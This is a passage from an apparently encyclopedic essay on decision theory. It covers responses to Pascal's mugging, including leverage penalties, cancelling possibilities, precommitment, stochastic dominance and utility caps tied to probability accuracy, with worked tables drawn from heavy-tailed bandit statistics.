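The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for the probability to fall. Few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so an agent should think it unlikely that it is one of those few. Yudkowsky develops this idea in *Pascal's Muggle* and calls it a leverage penalty. Suppose that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any outcome, and that at most ten such outcomes can settle any one person's fate. Then someone picked at random from everyone who ever exists has at most a 100/X chance of deciding the fate of X people.

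Together with a preference for simple hypotheses, the penalty makes expected utility converge. If the shortest program that describes a hypothesis has K bits, the hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The number of lives that the agent can expect to affect through it is then at most

X × 2⁻ᴷ × 100/X = 100 × 2⁻ᴷ

If no program is the beginning of another, the programs' weights add up to at most 1. Before seeing any evidence, the agent therefore expects to affect at most 100 lives through all the hypotheses together. After that, the importance of a mugger depends on how strong his evidence is, regardless of how many lives he mentions.

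The penalty can also force an agent to reject strong evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) of lives. When the agent refuses, he tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of the universe. The agent still refuses, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Human eyes can't take in that much, and the chance that the agent's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the scene is always higher than one in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that fit everything astronomers know about dark energy. The agent rejects them too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

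The damage is limited to numbers of that kind. *Pascal's Muggle* supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The penalty gives this a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes only about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that under a 1/X prior, humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming would start at around one in a trillion. But 40 bits of evidence would overcome that, and climate science supplies far more. The essay's stronger objection is that if the universe contains infinitely many people, everyone might be able to affect X of them, and the argument for the penalty fails.

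A penalty based only on the number of people affected would not apply to the offer from Bostrom's mugger, who promises happy days to Pascal alone. The agent would also have to count periods of life, and find it just as surprising to be at the start of an immensely long life.

Yudkowsky finds the resulting attitude odd but cannot see a better prior. An agent could revise the prior whenever it saw something as extraordinary as the sky opening. It would then be open to good evidence, but its expected-utility sums would no longer be guaranteed to converge.

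### The muggers nobody mentioned

Hiller and Hasan propose a different response to the mugger. In their version, a stranger steps into the alley and asks Pascal what might happen if he keeps his wallet. One of the mugger's companions might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. That is extremely improbable, but Pascal has no reason to think it less probable than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger's trick was to draw attention to one remote possibility without mentioning its rivals.

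An agent may therefore ignore a remote possibility if it finds an equal one favoring the other option, but it may not ignore small probabilities in general. If Pascal fears that the mugger will knock him out, he can split the danger into separate tiny possibilities, one for each quadrillionth of a second when it might happen. But stepping back makes every one of them less likely, so no equal possibilities cancel them out. Nor can an agent ignore the slight harm of a needless drive, since the emissions are more likely to make the world worse than better.

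Yudkowsky's readers had already suggested that the possibilities might cancel, which requires their probabilities to be almost exactly equal. With 10¹⁸ days at stake and a wallet worth one day, they must match to within 10⁻¹⁸. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, and that the mugger's speech is evidence against him, because someone with such powers would hardly need a wallet. But lacking a reason to think one probability higher doesn't give Pascal a reason to think them equal. If he can't say which is higher, a credal set describes his position better than exact equality, and maximality then permits him to pay or refuse.

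Hiller and Hasan also claim that their solution is consistent with classical decision theory. That is true if the remote possibilities on each side have a finite total value. If both totals are infinite, the difference between them is undefined, and crossing out matching pairs is a rule added to the classical theory.

### Binding oneself in advance

Whatever prize a St Petersburg ticket turns out to carry, an agent who learns it will pay to swap the ticket for another. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* suggests that the agent could avoid this fee by committing itself to keeping the ticket. The essay compares this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's puzzle about a hitchhiker in the desert. A driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if the driver can tell that he will pay on arrival. Once there, the hitchhiker would rather not pay, so he does better if he can bind himself to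 pay beforehand.

The ticket holder has to give up more than the hitchhiker. If the ticket wins 2 units, keeping that prize means turning down a new game, offered for a fee of one unit, that the agent values above every finite prize.

The same method works against McGee's series of bets, in which accepting every bet loses 1 unit for certain. An agent that commits to only the first n bets has an expected gain of 2 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 1.999 for ten bets. Taking one more bet is always slightly better, so no plan is best, but the agent gives up almost nothing by stopping at ten.

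The essay questions whether precommitment solves the problem in general, since the idea comes from a single case. It describes commitments as "messy, risky and ad hoc" and a bounded utility function as safer. Precommitment doesn't help against Pascal's mugger, because the plan with the highest expected utility is to pay him, as Russell's Pascal found after allowing for any finite amount of error.

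### Gambling against an uncertain background

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a rule that does not use expectations: an agent should reject any option that another stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. On its own, this rule is very weak. It permits an agent to choose a sure gain of 1 over a 99% chance of a million, because the sure gain has a better chance of reaching 1.

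The rule becomes stronger when the agent is uncertain about things that its choice does not affect. Someone choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on her other assets. Similarly, an agent that cares about all the value in the world doesn't know how much exists beyond what its choice affects. Tarsney shows that with enough background uncertainty of this kind, an option with a higher expectation dominates its rival. Dominance is much harder to achieve when the higher expectation comes from a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

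The following illustration is this reference's own. Let the background value follow a double-exponential distribution, in which the chance of being more than t above or below the centre shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/s). The larger s is, the greater the uncertainty. A chance p of gaining G then dominates a sure gain of 1 exactly when

p × (1 − e^(−G/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/s)

With s = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 0.001:

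| Gamble, compared with a sure 1 | Expected gain | Must the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 20 | 2 | Yes |
| 1% chance of 200 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.1% chance of 2,000 | 2 | No |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10¹² | 1,000,000 | No |

In the last two rows neither option dominates, so the agent may choose either. The bracket on the left can never exceed 1, so no prize obliges the agent to take a chance of less than about one in a thousand. Because the agent is ignorant about the rest of the world, it faces the same requirement as if it had the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−G/s), even though its values have no bound.

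The height of that ceiling depends on how ignorant the agent is. If s is ten billion, the agent must choose a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 1.1 billion lives over a sure gain of one life. Wilkinson uses the same mechanism to argue for fanaticism.

The rule also depends on the shape of the background's tails. If the background follows a bell curve, the gamble never dominates, however wide the curve is. Even a 99% chance of gaining a million does not dominate a sure gain of 1, because the sure gain cuts the chance of ending up at extremely low levels of total value by more than 99%. With a standard deviation of 1,000, this happens only at levels thousands of standard deviations below the centre, so the agent's duties depend on probabilities that no evidence could check.

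Tarsney assumes that the agent can assign precise probabilities to everything relevant. In the table's second row, the gamble's chance of reaching any given level exceeds the sure gain's by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Errors that affect the two options differently could easily reverse such a small advantage, though errors in the shared background partly cancel.

### A cap that rises with knowledge

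An agent might prefer a procedure that gives every act a number. It could cap utility, as a bounded agent does, but base the cap on how accurate its probabilities are, raising it as they improve. The derivation below is original to this reference.

Suppose that utility is never negative and that the agent's probability for any event, given any act, is wrong by at most δ. Suppose also that for every act, the true chance of a utility above x is at most

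C / x^(1+α)

where C and α are positive numbers. This second assumption limits how heavy the tail can be.

The agent treats every utility above M as M. As in the proof of the limit on regret, errors in its probabilities below M change the expected utility by at most δM. The agent also leaves out the chance of exceeding each level above M, which adds up to at most

∫ C / x^(1+α) dx, from M to infinity, which equals C / (α × M^α)

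The error in the act's expected utility is therefore at most

δM + C / (α × M^α)

Raising M increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when δ = C / M^(1+α), or

M = (C/δ)^(1/(1+α))

With C = 1, this gives:

| Tail limit | Cap and largest error if δ = 10⁻⁴ | Cap and largest error if δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 22; 0.003 | 100; 0.00015 |
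| α = 1 | 100; 0.02 | 1,000; 0.002 |
| α = 0.5 | 464; 0.14 | 10,000; 0.03 |

An agent that picks the act with the highest capped value loses at most twice the error shown. The chance that an outcome's value exceeds the best cap is at most δ, so the agent stops distinguishing between outcomes just where their probability becomes too small for it to tell from zero. This gives a reason for a threshold that defenders of small-probability discounting had to choose.

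As δ shrinks, the cap rises without limit and the error approaches zero. The agent can therefore keep expected unbounded utility as its criterion and use a capped calculation as its procedure, without having to decide that a life can't get any better after some number of happy years.

The same calculation works for losses if the agent uses a floor, and the result depends heavily on the tail limit. Suppose the agent counts each death as a loss of 1 and accepts Kosonen's estimate that an asteroid has a one-in-15-billion chance of killing eight billion people this century. If α = 1, C must be at least about 4.3 billion. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the best floor is at about 65 million deaths, and the largest error is about 130 deaths, whereas without a floor it could reach 8,000. To get this smaller error, the agent must treat a disaster that kills everyone as no worse than one that kills 65 million.

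### Learning from heavy tails

Statisticians use limits of this kind in the related bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts and tries to lose as little as possible compared with always playing the best one. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) allows single payouts to be arbitrarily large and assumes only that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u, where X is a payout and ε lies between 0 and 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a payout above x is then at most u/x^(1+ε), which is the tail limit above with u for C and ε for α.

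One of their methods counts the payout on play t only if its size is at most

(u × t / ln(1/η))^(1/(1+ε))

where η is the probability of failure that the agent will accept. The method treats larger payouts as zero. The limit has the same form as the cap above, with ln(1/η)/t in place of δ, so it loosens as data accumulate. With u = ε = 1 and η = 1%:

| Plays of the machine | Largest payout that counts | Error bound for the average |
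|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 0.086 |
| 1,000,000 | 466 | 0.0086 |

Heavier tails slow learning, whatever method the agent uses. Bubeck and colleagues compare two machines with average payouts of 0.1 and 0.05. If ε = 1, both can pay 10, with probabilities of 1% and 0.5%. If ε = 0.5, both can pay 100, with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05%. In the second case, the agent must wait far longer to see the difference, and its unavoidable long-run loss is about ten times as large.

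Ignoring large payouts also makes the result depend on where the zero point is. Adding the same amount to every payout can change which machine the agent chooses, and the rising cap has the same fault. Bubeck and colleagues avoid it by using the median of means, in which the agent divides its data into blocks, averages each block and takes the middle average. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) gives a theorem that no estimate of the mean can reduce the error by more than a constant factor compared with this one. An agent can calculate the median of means without knowing u, but it needs u to know how far off the result might be.

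*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) points out that both methods fail if the tail is so heavy that no average exists, and proposes averaging medians instead. An agent can still compare such machines this way, but it is no longer comparing their expected utilities, because those don't exist.

Unlike a gambler who can play a machine a million times, Pascal cannot meet a million magicians and record how many pay. His δ for such claims therefore stays large, which keeps his cap low.

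### When the mugger disputes the limit

The rising cap relies on the tail limit, which the agent has to know or assume. A modest mistake about that limit increases the error modestly. For example, if the agent uses α = 1 when the correct value is 0.5, with C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, its largest error is about 0.064 instead of 0.03.

The mugger, however, denies that any such limit exists and claims that he can deliver any number of happy days. If Pascal gives this claim a fixed probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and acts on it, then for any x, a large enough promise keeps the chance of exceeding x at 10⁻¹⁶ or more, so no choice of C and α can be right. With C = α = 1, the claim already breaks the limit at 10⁸ days. If Pascal averages over the views that the limit holds and that it does not, the second view dominates the calculation, just as the unbounded view did when he was unsure whether utility had a bound.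 The limit protects him only if he follows it as a rule instead of treating it as a hypothesis to weigh by its probability.

A tail limit still has an advantage over a bound on utility, because the agent can revise it in response to evidence without changing its values. Suppose muggers of this kind paid out 10,000 units in one case out of a hundred, and independent observers confirmed it. With α = 1, C would then have to be at least a million. An agent with δ = 10⁻⁶ would raise its cap from 1,000 to a million and take such offers more seriously, unlike the man who ignored the hole in the sky. But it needs a record of payments to do this, which a mugger who makes a single enormous offer does not have.
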